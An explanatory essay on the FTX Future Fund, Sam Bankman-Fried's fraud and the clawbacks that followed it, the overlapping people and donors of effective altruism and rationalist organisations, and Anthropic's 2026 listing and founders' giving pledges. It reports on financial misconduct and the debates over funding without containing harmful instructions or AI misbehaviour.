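Bankman-Fried came across effective altruism through the utilitarian forum Felicifia. In 2012, as a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had lunch with William MacAskill. According to Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, MacAskill became his moral adviser. Torres, one of effective altruism's harshest critics, writes that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried. That is a little overstated, because he was already a utilitarian when he met MacAskill, but the lunch did lead him to decide, at 20, to earn to give.

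He left his job as a trader at the Wall Street firm Jane Street in 2017 and worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism. That autumn he started a trading firm, Alameda Research, in Berkeley, to profit from the higher price Bitcoin often had in Asia than in the United States. If a coin costs $10,000 in one country and $11,000 in another, a trader who can move money quickly between them can make up to 10% on each trade.

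Alameda was almost entirely a project of effective altruists. Its co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had run the Centre for Effective Altruism. Wealthy members of the movement, including Jaan Tallinn, lent it money to trade with. Caroline Ellison, an effective altruist who had also worked at Jane Street, joined in 2018 and later ran the firm. Two of Bankman-Fried's friends, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, wrote most of the software for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he opened in 2019.

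The FTX Foundation followed in 2021 and announced its largest programme, the Future Fund, in February 2022 (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Nick Beckstead left Open Philanthropy to run the Fund, with MacAskill, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan as his first colleagues. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Ellison, Wang and Singh. The donors and the staff were effective altruists before the Fund existed, so the community founded it in the strict sense.

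### Giving money away quickly

The Fund planned to spend at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could spend up to $1 billion. Large grantmakers usually study a field, talk to applicants and take months to decide. Beckstead's team wanted to find out whether a small staff could hand out much more money much faster, and tried three methods.

The first was an open call. Anyone could fill in a short form within three weeks, and more than 1,700 people did. The staff funded 69 of them, about 4%.

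The second was regranting. The Fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and about six months to spend them. Regrantors recommended grants on their own judgment. The staff checked mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually approved grants within 72 hours. In *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), the Fund promised to pay regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants. The Fund kept regrantors' names secret. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant so the student could turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity. The staff approved it within a day.

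The staff chose the remaining grants themselves. Their June 2022 update on the EA Forum counts 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Method | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | $377,000 |
| Chosen by staff | 25 | about $73 million | $2.9 million |

The fund's experiments attracted most of the attention, but more than half the money went to grants that the staff chose themselves, in the conventional way. The staff wrote that other funders would probably have paid for the best of these grants. They liked regranting best. Most regrants were for projects they would not otherwise have heard of, and regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. But more than half of the regrantors had not yet made a grant.

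Effective altruism itself received the most money of any cause, at $34 million, followed by work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe at $30 million and AI at $20 million. The largest grants the staff described were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which makes longtermist grants, and $5 million each to the Atlas Fellowship, for talented high school students, and to Ought, for its AI research assistant, Elicit. Smaller sums went to SecureBio, which works on early warning of epidemics, and to a prize for criticism of effective altruism. *The New York Times* reported that the Fund had committed about $160 million by September.

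Some of this work lasted. The Fund awarded AI Impacts, a research group, up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known survey of machine-learning researchers. AI Impacts published the results in August 2022, and people still quote the median answer, a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to an outcome as bad as human extinction. SecureBio continued after the Fund closed, as did Elicit, which became a company. But the Fund existed for less than nine months, which was long enough to show that its staff could make grants quickly but too short for anyone to find out whether they had made them well. The staff were still designing a standard way to estimate the cost-effectiveness of their grants when it closed.

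The Fund's paperwork was sparse. Under the launch announcement, a research administrator at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for the foundation's full name and its charitable status in the Bahamas, where FTX was based. Another, at Irvine, wrote that the university had been unable to confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity. New foundations are often disorganised, so this did not prove anything worse, but the administrators were asking as part of routine procedures, and most grantees did not ask.

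### How the customers' money went missing

An exchange like FTX is supposed to hold its customers' deposits and return them on request. FTX let Alameda take them in two ways.

In its early days FTX had trouble opening a bank account, so customers who wanted to buy cryptocurrency with dollars sent the dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX credited the customers on its website, and Alameda spent the money.

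The second way was through FTX's software. If an ordinary customer borrowed to trade and lost too much, the program sold the customer's holdings before the balance fell below zero. On Bankman-Fried's instructions, Wang wrote an exception that let Alameda go far below zero and keep withdrawing. The Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison — Direct (Part 1)* records lawyers questioning him about these privileges at the trial. Whatever Alameda withdrew beyond its own balance belonged to other customers.

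Ellison put the total at about $14 billion, some of which Alameda later repaid, according to the summary of her evidence in the Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*. The money funded trading, investments, political donations and loans to insiders. In mid-2022 cryptocurrency prices fell and Alameda's outside lenders asked for their loans back. Alameda used customers' money to repay them because it could not do so otherwise. To reassure the lenders, Ellison prepared several versions of Alameda's accounts, and Bankman-Fried chose one that hid roughly $10 billion borrowed from FTX's customers.

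A theft like this can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose customers' accounts show a total of $100 and Alameda has taken $60. FTX can still pay the first $40 of withdrawals, so withdrawals reveal the missing $60 only if customers ask for more than $40 at once.

On 2 November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later the head of Binance, a larger exchange, announced that it would sell its FTT. The token's price fell, and customers rushed to withdraw billions of dollars. FTX stopped allowing withdrawals on the 8th and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th, with about $8 billion of customers' money missing.

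### The resignations and the courts

The Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November, Reynolds (2022) reported the next day in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. In a letter to grantees, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

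Ellison, Wang and Singh pleaded guilty and testified against Bankman-Fried. In November 2023 a New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Wang and Singh avoided prison, and Ellison received two years. She left custody in January 2026, according to *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026).

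Bankman-Fried lost the appeal of his fraud conviction in June 2026. The judges called the government's evidence "conservatively stated, robust", according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). He had argued that he could have repaid FTX's customers in full. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the judges thought this did not matter and also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) reports that he lost again in a federal appeals court in August.

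His argument has some surface appeal because the bankruptcy lawyers recovered enough, partly by selling a stake in the AI company Anthropic, to pay most customers about 119% of what FTX owed them on the day it failed. But the claims were valued in dollars at November 2022 prices. A customer who had one bitcoin on FTX had a claim of about $16,900 and got back about $20,000, whereas a bitcoin cost more than $75,000 in September 2026. Taking customers' money was also still theft, even if the bets made with it succeeded.

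### Returning the grants

A bankrupt company's managers can demand back money it paid out before it failed, which lawyers call a clawback. American law generally lets them recover payments from the two years before the bankruptcy if the company was insolvent at the time and got nothing of similar value in return. Grants fit that description closely because a donor gets nothing back, and the Future Fund made all its grants in the nine months before the bankruptcy.

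Some researchers never received the money the Fund had promised them, while others tried to repay their grants before a court could order it, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's digest of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety laboratory that Paul Christiano founded, said within weeks that it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it instead.

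A charity can easily repay a grant if the money is still in the bank. If it received $500,000 and has already spent $300,000 on salaries, it has to raise that $300,000 from other donors, whose money then goes to FTX's creditors instead of the research they meant to fund.

Effective Ventures, the federation that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, made the biggest repayment. In December 2023 its British and American charities agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, settled a claim of close to $5 million.

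Soon after FTX collapsed, Britain's Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry into whether the trustees of the British half of Effective Ventures had protected the charity's money and managed their conflicts of interest. It found that they had acted quickly and properly after the collapse, but it did not settle whether people in the movement should have trusted Bankman-Fried.

### What the leaders had heard

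In the spring of 2018, about half of Alameda's staff had resigned, including Mac Aulay. They thought Bankman-Fried took reckless risks, kept poor records and could not be trusted. Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* in March 2023 that between 2018 and 2019 several of them took their concerns to leaders of effective altruism, including MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky. They also complained about his sexual relationships with subordinates. None of them told Alter that they had foreseen a fraud on this scale, and one said there had been no "smoking gun".

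So the leaders had heard that he was dishonest and careless, but nobody had told them that he was taking customers' deposits. He could not have done so in 2018, because FTX did not yet exist. A split at a start-up can also look like a quarrel between people who disliked working together. Four years later the firm its critics had expected to fail seemed to be worth billions, which must have made the critics look wrong.

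Even so, MacAskill and Beckstead ran Bankman-Fried's fund as well as accepting his money. In March 2022 MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was about to bid for Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" The messages became public later that year in a lawsuit over the purchase.

Their defenders point out that FTX also deceived professional investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia put more than $200 million into FTX and lost it all, and pension funds and a Singaporean state investment company also lost their investments. These investors had analysts, lawyers and some access to FTX's accounts, so the defenders argue that a philosopher could hardly have found a theft they missed.

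This is a good answer to the claim that the leaders should have detected the fraud, but a much weaker one to the complaint that they vouched for him. Investors who asked about his character could ask the leaders of effective altruism, whose good opinion helped make him look trustworthy. The people who had left Alameda gave those leaders a source of information that most investors lacked. Investors also spread their money over many companies and expect some to fail, whereas a movement has only one reputation.

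Effective Ventures hired the American law firm Mintz to investigate, and published a summary in 2024. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud. Effective Ventures did not publish the full report, and the investigation covered only its own organisations, so nobody has publicly investigated how the wider movement handled the warnings. In November 2026 Nathan Young, an effective altruist who writes about forecasting, argued that Open Philanthropy should have paid for investigations of both Bankman-Fried and its own main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Young (2026), in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, admits that this would have been awkward. The investigations would have been cheap compared with $26.8 million.

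### Did the ideas contribute?

Ellison told the jury that Bankman-Fried considered himself a utilitarian and did not believe rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" could be justified on utilitarian grounds. She also remembered him saying that he would accept a coin toss that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good.

That is a good bet by expected value alone. If heads makes the world 2.1 times as good, the average result of one toss is 1.05 times the starting value. Someone who accepts the bet once has the same reason to accept it again. After ten tosses the average is about 1.6 times the starting value, but only because there is a 1 in 1,024 chance of an enormous gain. In every other case the world has been destroyed. An owner who runs a company this way will almost certainly ruin it eventually, and FTX's customers had not agreed to take that risk.

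MacAskill replied, on the day of the bankruptcy, that he and other leaders had always warned against doing harm for the sake of a good end, and he quoted real passages from his own book and from Toby Ord and Karnofsky as evidence. Most effective altruists who earned to give did so honestly, and plenty of people who have never heard of expected value commit fraud. Still, a movement that admires people for making very large sums, and for taking risks most people would refuse, ought to expect that some of them will ignore the warnings, as Bankman-Fried did when, after reading this material for a decade, he concluded that the rules did not apply to him.

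### Manifund and Caroline Ellison

In 2026 the argument about FTX started again over a job. Manifund, a small charity, runs a website where people raise money for projects, many of them in AI safety. It also runs a regranting programme every year, according to *Work at Manifund or Mox* (Carol N, 2026). By its own count it has given almost $20 million to nearly 500 projects. Its founder, Austin Chen, copied much of its approach from the Future Fund, which had also backed his earlier company, the prediction site Manifold Markets.

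On 11 September 2026 Chen announced that he had hired Ellison, who had been working at Manifund since July under the name "Carol". *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) gives his reasons: he liked her old blog, felt indebted to the Future Fund, and believed in redemption for someone who had admitted her guilt, helped to repay creditors and served her sentence. He also said she was good at the work and had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions. He apologised for the pseudonym but defended using it. Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry and understood why people might not want to work with her.

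The comments were mostly hostile. The writer Cate Hall called the hire "truly terrible judgment" that would hurt other effective altruist organisations too. Another commenter observed that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Chen had invited questions. He had written that his debt to the Fund was one reason he considered her at all, and had listed this separately from his reasons for hiring her.

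Zachary Robinson, the Centre for Effective Altruism's chief executive, then wrote that Ellison "hasn't done the work" to regain the community's trust. He added that his organisation would stop giving Manifund a platform, for example by refusing it recruiting booths at the Centre's events. *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* (Toon, 2026) quotes Chen's reply to another critic that this "might be lights out for Manifund". *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?* (Derschowitz, 2026) notes that by November Ellison was also a character in *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX.

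The FTX estate was also suing Chen. It sued Manifold Markets in 2024 for $508,000, and in July 2025 it added the charity that became Manifund and raised the claim to at least $1,508,000. The extra million matches the Future Fund's investment in Manifold. Piancey thinks it looks bad for a charity to hold on to money that creditors are claiming while it employs one of the people who defrauded them. Chen is entitled to contest the claim, and hiring Ellison does not change what he owes. But a charity depends on donors trusting it to be careful with their money, and he had hidden from them that he had hired Ellison, which they would have wanted to know.

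There is also a reasonable case for the hire. Ellison pleaded guilty, testified for three days and went to prison, and she has to work somewhere. A supervised programming job is a modest way to start again. The objection to hiring her is strongest for Manifund in particular, because it handles money for the movement that her crime damaged most.

Young's post in November was about regranting in general, which he thought had returned to something like the freewheeling mood of 2022. He had heard that in some groups of friends people performed for those they believed to be regrantors, and that one regrantor had given money to people they found attractive. In a comment on the post, Chen respected the Future Fund's reason for keeping regrantors' names secret, which was to avoid distorting people's behaviour, but doubted that the secrecy had worked. Manifund, by contrast, publishes its regrantors'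 names.

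## The people and donors the organisations had in common

Manifund's founder received money from the Future Fund, copied its methods and later hired one of its donors. Such connections are common among the organisations around effective altruism and the rationalist community, and some critics conclude that friends are funding one another. How fair this criticism is depends on who worked where, who paid them, and how much of the money stayed within the group.

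### Ten people with several roles

Each person below worked for, ran or paid for at least two of the organisations.

| Person | Earlier role | Later roles |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | GiveWell, co-founder, 2007 | Open Philanthropy, until 2024; Anthropic, from 2025 |
| Nick Beckstead | Future of Humanity Institute, until 2014 | Open Philanthropy, from 2014; FTX Future Fund, 2022 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Singularity Institute (later MIRI), head, 2011–15 | Open Philanthropy, from 2015 |
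| Carl Shulman | Writer for Overcoming Bias and Felicifia, late 2000s | Singularity Institute, around 2010; Future of Humanity Institute, 2010s |
| Anna Salamon | Singularity Institute, from 2008 | Center for Applied Rationality, from 2012 |
| Andrew Critch | Center for Applied Rationality, co-founder, 2012 | MIRI, 2016 paper on logical induction; Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Oliver Habryka | EA Global conference, 2015 | LessWrong team, from 2017; Lightcone Infrastructure, from 2021 |
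| Toby Ord | Future of Humanity Institute, from 2006 | Giving What We Can, 2009; Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| William MacAskill | Giving What We Can, 2009 | 80,000 Hours and Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011; FTX Future Fund, 2022 |
| Jaan Tallinn | MetaMed, investor, 2012 | Alameda Research, lender; Survival and Flourishing Fund, main donor |

The table leaves out people who stayed at one organisation, so it can't show how common such moves were. GiveWell had existed for eight years when Muehlhauser left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for Open Philanthropy. He is the only one of the ten who went from running a rationalist organisation to working at GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, who became the rationalists' most important funder, never worked for one of their organisations.

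Later organisations shared more people and donors from the start. The Future Fund, which opened in 2022, took its first staff from Open Philanthropy and the Oxford groups and gave money to nearly all the other organisations.

### A week in one house

In the summer of 2013, members of most of these groups spent a week in the San Francisco Bay Area at the first Effective Altruism Summit. Leverage Research, a local group with its own theories of psychology, organised it. Its director, Geoff Anders, had attended a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) the year before, and CFAR's *Helping effective altruists be even more effective* quotes his reason for inviting CFAR to teach. He thought that if each person left with one new technique, the whole movement would achieve more.

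HuffPost put attendance at the summit at 60. Holly Morgan of The Life You Can Save, a charity named after Peter Singer's book on giving, counted 75 people besides herself in *Effective Altruism Summit*, her day-by-day blog account. Eight organisations introduced themselves on the first day. Four (Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, The Life You Can Save and a student network) encouraged people to give or to choose useful careers, and one worked on animals. The other three were the Center, MIRI and Leverage.

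The Center's staff taught on three of the days. For one session, according to The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit*, they took everyone to a shopping mall to practise approaching strangers. One participant taught a passer-by to play chess. Morgan hoped to persuade people to pledge money to charity, but lost $80 to salespeople.

The four main speakers were Singer (by video call), Karnofsky, Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel, who had funded some of the groups present. Thiel argued that the world needs new technology more than it needs to spread existing technology to more people. When Morgan questioned him, he said this would be better for poor countries too. His argument ran against the advice of GiveWell, which recommended donating to distribute mosquito nets, an existing technology. Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, was speaking the next day. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared donating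 to the local pet shelter with filling the reachable universe with years of healthy life, which he said "is also cute".

The summit shows that the groups knew one another by 2013, but it makes the rationalists look more important than they were, because the hosts were close to them, chose the programme and held the event in the region where most rationalists lived. *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, a post from the following week, ranked the movement's causes by apparent size, with poverty first and the far future third. It also said that the Center officially taught reasoning to anyone but in practice concentrated on altruists.

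Leverage ran a larger summit in 2014, and its *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014) invited LessWrong readers on the grounds that rationality and existential risk were more than ever part of the movement. The main event in 2015 brought more than 400 people to Google's campus, and Elon Musk spoke there.

### How effective altruists found the movement

Morgan met many people at the summit who had arrived through LessWrong, and a survey the next year suggested that this was common. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed answers from 813 people who called themselves effective altruists. Of these, 255 (31%) said they had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, 119 (15%) through a friend and only 39 (5%) through GiveWell.

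The figure for LessWrong is probably too high, because the researchers advertised the survey there but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. They warned that this might have distorted the results. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated at the time that the world had between 1,000 and 2,000 effective altruists. Even if there were 2,000, and the survey reached everyone who came through LessWrong, those 255 people would be 13% of the movement. LessWrong therefore probably introduced between an eighth and a third of the early members.

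The researchers also asked which groups had helped people become more involved, and allowed several answers. LessWrong came first with 316 mentions, followed by GiveWell with 267. So GiveWell introduced few people to effective altruism but influenced many who had already found it.

The share of people who first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong then fell. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, it was 9.6%, while 42.7% of respondents said GiveWell had been important in getting them involved. In 2024, when 2,078 people took the survey, LessWrong's share as a first source was in single figures. About 20% said it had been important in getting them involved, compared with 34% for GiveWell and 59% for 80,000 Hours.

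According to a reply under *EA Survey 2022*, GiveWell introduced about as many people to effective altruism as in earlier years, but its share fell because other routes, such as podcasts and student groups, grew faster. More than 3,500 people answered the 2022 survey.

These surveys also miss most of GiveWell's supporters. More than 35,000 donors gave through it in 2025, several times the highest estimate of the effective altruism movement's size in 2019. Most of them probably do not consider themselves effective altruists and would not fill in the surveys.

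Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey of people doing longtermist work provides slight evidence that the communities grew up separately. At least 13 of 217 respondents discovered two of the groups independently, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and learned only later that the groups were connected. Nobody asked respondents about this directly, so the true number is probably higher.

### Who paid

The same few fortunes supported many of these organisations, though on very different scales.

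| Donor | Source of the fortune | What they supported | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, through Good Ventures | Facebook | GiveWell's charities, the Oxford groups, MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality, LessWrong | Over $4 billion by late 2025, to all causes |
| Jaan Tallinn, largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Skype | MIRI, Lightcone and others working on existential risk | About $152 million through the fund, including other donors' money |
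| Peter Thiel | PayPal and Facebook | The Singularity Institute and its summits, MetaMed | $250,000 to the institute in the year to February 2011 |
| Vitalik Buterin | The cryptocurrency Ethereum | MIRI | About $4.4 million in 2021 |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | The Long Now Foundation's Clock and Long Bets | $42 million for the Clock by 2018 |

According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. That is about twice the figure Coefficient Giving reported for Tuna and Moskovitz a year earlier, so it probably includes promises and other donors' money. On either figure, nobody else has directed nearly as much. Coefficient Giving now recommends as much money in two months as the Survival and Flourishing Fund has since it began.

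Smaller donors could still matter a great deal to a small organisation. Thiel's $250,000 was between a third and a half of what the Singularity Institute raised that year, when GiveWell was advising people not to donate to the institute. Buterin's gift was worth more than half of what MIRI spent in a typical year. In 2021 he made a far larger gift, cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, to the Future of Life Institute, another charity concerned with the dangers of AI.

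The Long Now Foundation hardly appears in this network. None of the ten people in the first table has held a post there, it is not among the groups that attendees listed at the 2013 summit, and its main patrons (Bezos, Nathan Myhrvold and Jacqui Safra) are not the people who funded the others. Its founders had money and friends in Silicon Valley before the other donors in the table made their fortunes.

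### How Tallinn's fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has no large staff to study applications, assembles a panel of judges, called recommenders, once or twice a year. The fund says its figures come from the judges' and funders' estimates of *marginal utility*, the good that the next dollar would do at each organisation. These estimates usually fall as the grant grows, because a charity's first $100,000 might pay for its only researcher, while its tenth $100,000 might pay for a nicer office.

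The funders decide what share of the money each judge in effect controls. A program then assigns each judge's share, a little at a time, to whichever organisation that judge thinks would use it best, given what the organisation has already received. The funders make the final decision.

Suppose three judges control $100,000 each. One thinks charity A is by far the best applicant. The other two think A is worthless and prefer B to C, but agree that B needs only $100,000. The program gives A the first judge's $100,000 and splits the other $200,000 equally between B and C. If the judges had voted on each charity, A would have lost two to one and received nothing.

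This suits a fund that wants to support unusual ideas, since an applicant has to convince only one person. It also exposes the fund to the unilateralist's curse that the Oxford researchers described, because one mistaken judge can back a harmful project. The funders' final decision is the main protection against this. Judges declare their conflicts of interest at the start and cannot direct money to an organisation with which they have one. This restriction is necessary because many possible judges know the applicants.

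The fund also gives individuals budgets to make faster grants between rounds. In *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) announced that Tallinn had given him $200,000 to distribute as he saw fit. The scheme later had about 20 volunteers with a combined $10 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, which credits Critch and Habryka with designing it. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, regularly receives grants from the fund. The fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, according to a notice on the grants site Granted AI.

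### Anthropic

Of all the AI companies, Anthropic has the closest ties to these circles. Pollard reports that two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, became friends as doctoral students while sharing a car to an event for academic fellowship holders. They spent the ride discussing how to identify the most effective charities, and Kaplan later joked about all the "largesse" they had to give away as students.

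Amodei was recommending GiveWell to friends by 2009. He joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011, read a draft of Karnofsky's critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and later advised Open Philanthropy on AI. Karnofsky married Amodei's sister Daniela in August 2017, five months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI, where both Amodeis came to work. In January 2025 Karnofsky joined Anthropic, where Daniela is president, to work on its responsible scaling policy, a set of rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. He had already left Open Philanthropy and had no control over its grants.

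The movement's donors also put money into the company. Tallinn led its first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz was another early investor. Sam Bankman-Fried bought a stake, which FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later sold. A spokesperson for Tuna and Moskovitz said they moved their shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The nonprofit's name is not public.

On 18 November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Together they hold about 1.69 billion shares, so at that price their pledges are worth about $112 billion. If 1% of that went to charities recommended by effective altruists, it would exceed everything Coefficient Giving granted in 2025.

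The pledge is not a contract, and the company's filing for its listing describes it as voluntary and revocable (Canelakes, 2026, *Voluntary, revocable*). The founders have not said who will receive the money or when, and they cannot sell most of their shares until well into 2027. They would lose little power by giving the shares away. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that a founder could donate 98% of their shares and still help to control the founders' block, which holds just over half of the shareholders' votes.

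Money from employees is more likely to arrive soon. About half of them take part in a scheme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity, adding three for each one from longer-serving staff and one for each one from newer staff. A long-serving employee who pledges $1 million of shares therefore directs $4 million. Employees have pledged about $23 billion, and the match would add about $53 billion at $95 a share. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and they may then leave the money for years in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay charities a minimum amount each year.

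Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion a few days after the listing, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The fund may have little to do with effective altruism, as Anthropic says it could support ordinary nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers whose jobs AI has affected. Its other recent giving has also been conventional. In November it promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, and the first recipients included a food bank and a firefighters' toy collection.

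Charities are preparing for donations from AI wealth. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects that wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving. According to Stan, Berger said this is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of the mobile phones recipients need to get the money. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for work on animals but told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to depend on one funder. His caution is sensible, since Anthropic's share price moved by more than $30 in its first three days of trading.

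### Does the movement fund itself?

The week of the listing, Jacobin argued that effective altruism's founding principles matter less than the "playground and safety net" it maintains for people around the technology industry. The magazine's main evidence is its own breakdown of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, in which AI safety and other long-term work received more than three times as much as global health and development. On this view, effective altruists use AI conferences, fellowships and think tanks to employ one another.

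Those figures divide the money by cause, but the accusation is about who receives it. A grant for AI safety may go to an effective altruist or to a university professor with no connection to the movement. No published figures separate the two, so nobody can calculate what share of the money stays within the movement.

A narrower test is how much money goes to enlarging the movement itself. A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* counted at least $211 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on community growth for longtermist purposes. That is about 5% of the $4 billion that Tuna and Moskovitz had given by late 2025, and a somewhat larger share of what they had given when the commenter wrote. The Future Fund gave a much larger share, about a quarter of its $132 million, to effective altruism.

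Defenders reply that small fields always share staff. When Salamon began working on the dangers of AI in 2008, she knew of about 20 others doing so, and a funder who refused to support friends of friends would have had nobody to support. This was a good excuse then, but it weakens as the field grows. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical research on AI safety in 2025. It had openly asked for proposals, which is the best way for a funder to find people it does not already know.

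Personal ties still matter in the movement. In the 2024 survey, 45% of respondents said that contact with other effective altruists had been important in getting them involved, as did 61% of the most committed. People who arrive through friends are likely to resemble those friends and to hear about the same jobs and grants.

The organisations also reply that they disclose their conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI, and Berger disclosed his wife's job at the training programme MATS. Disclosure lets outsiders be suspicious of a particular decision, but the person with the conflict may still make it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a stricter rule that bars judges from directing money to organisations with which they have a conflict.

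Jacobin also argues that AI safety fails the movement's own tests, because the problem can hardly be neglected when a company that calls safety its purpose is worth $1.5 trillion, and because nobody has found a reliable way to make advanced AI safe. The first argument confuses a company's value with its spending on safety. Coefficient Giving's $157 million for technical safety research in 2025 was about 0.2% of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised from its listing, and Anthropic raised that money to build AI as well as to make it safe. The lack of a reliable method is a more serious difficulty, though it could equally be a reason to pay for more research. Critics inside the movement share a third objection, that some safety research makes AI more capable and so brings the danger closer. For example, training models on human feedback, which Jan Leike helped to invent, made chatbots useful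 enough to sell.

The strongest reply to the *Jacobin* article is the money for global health. A week after the article appeared, Coefficient Giving raised its pledge for GiveWell's recommendations to an average of $1.5 billion a year until 2028. That is ten times what *Jacobin* counted for global health and development in 2025, and most of it will go to people in poor countries with no connection to the technology industry. But this money is only pledged, and by the end of November Coefficient Giving had granted little more than a third of what it had set aside for 2026.
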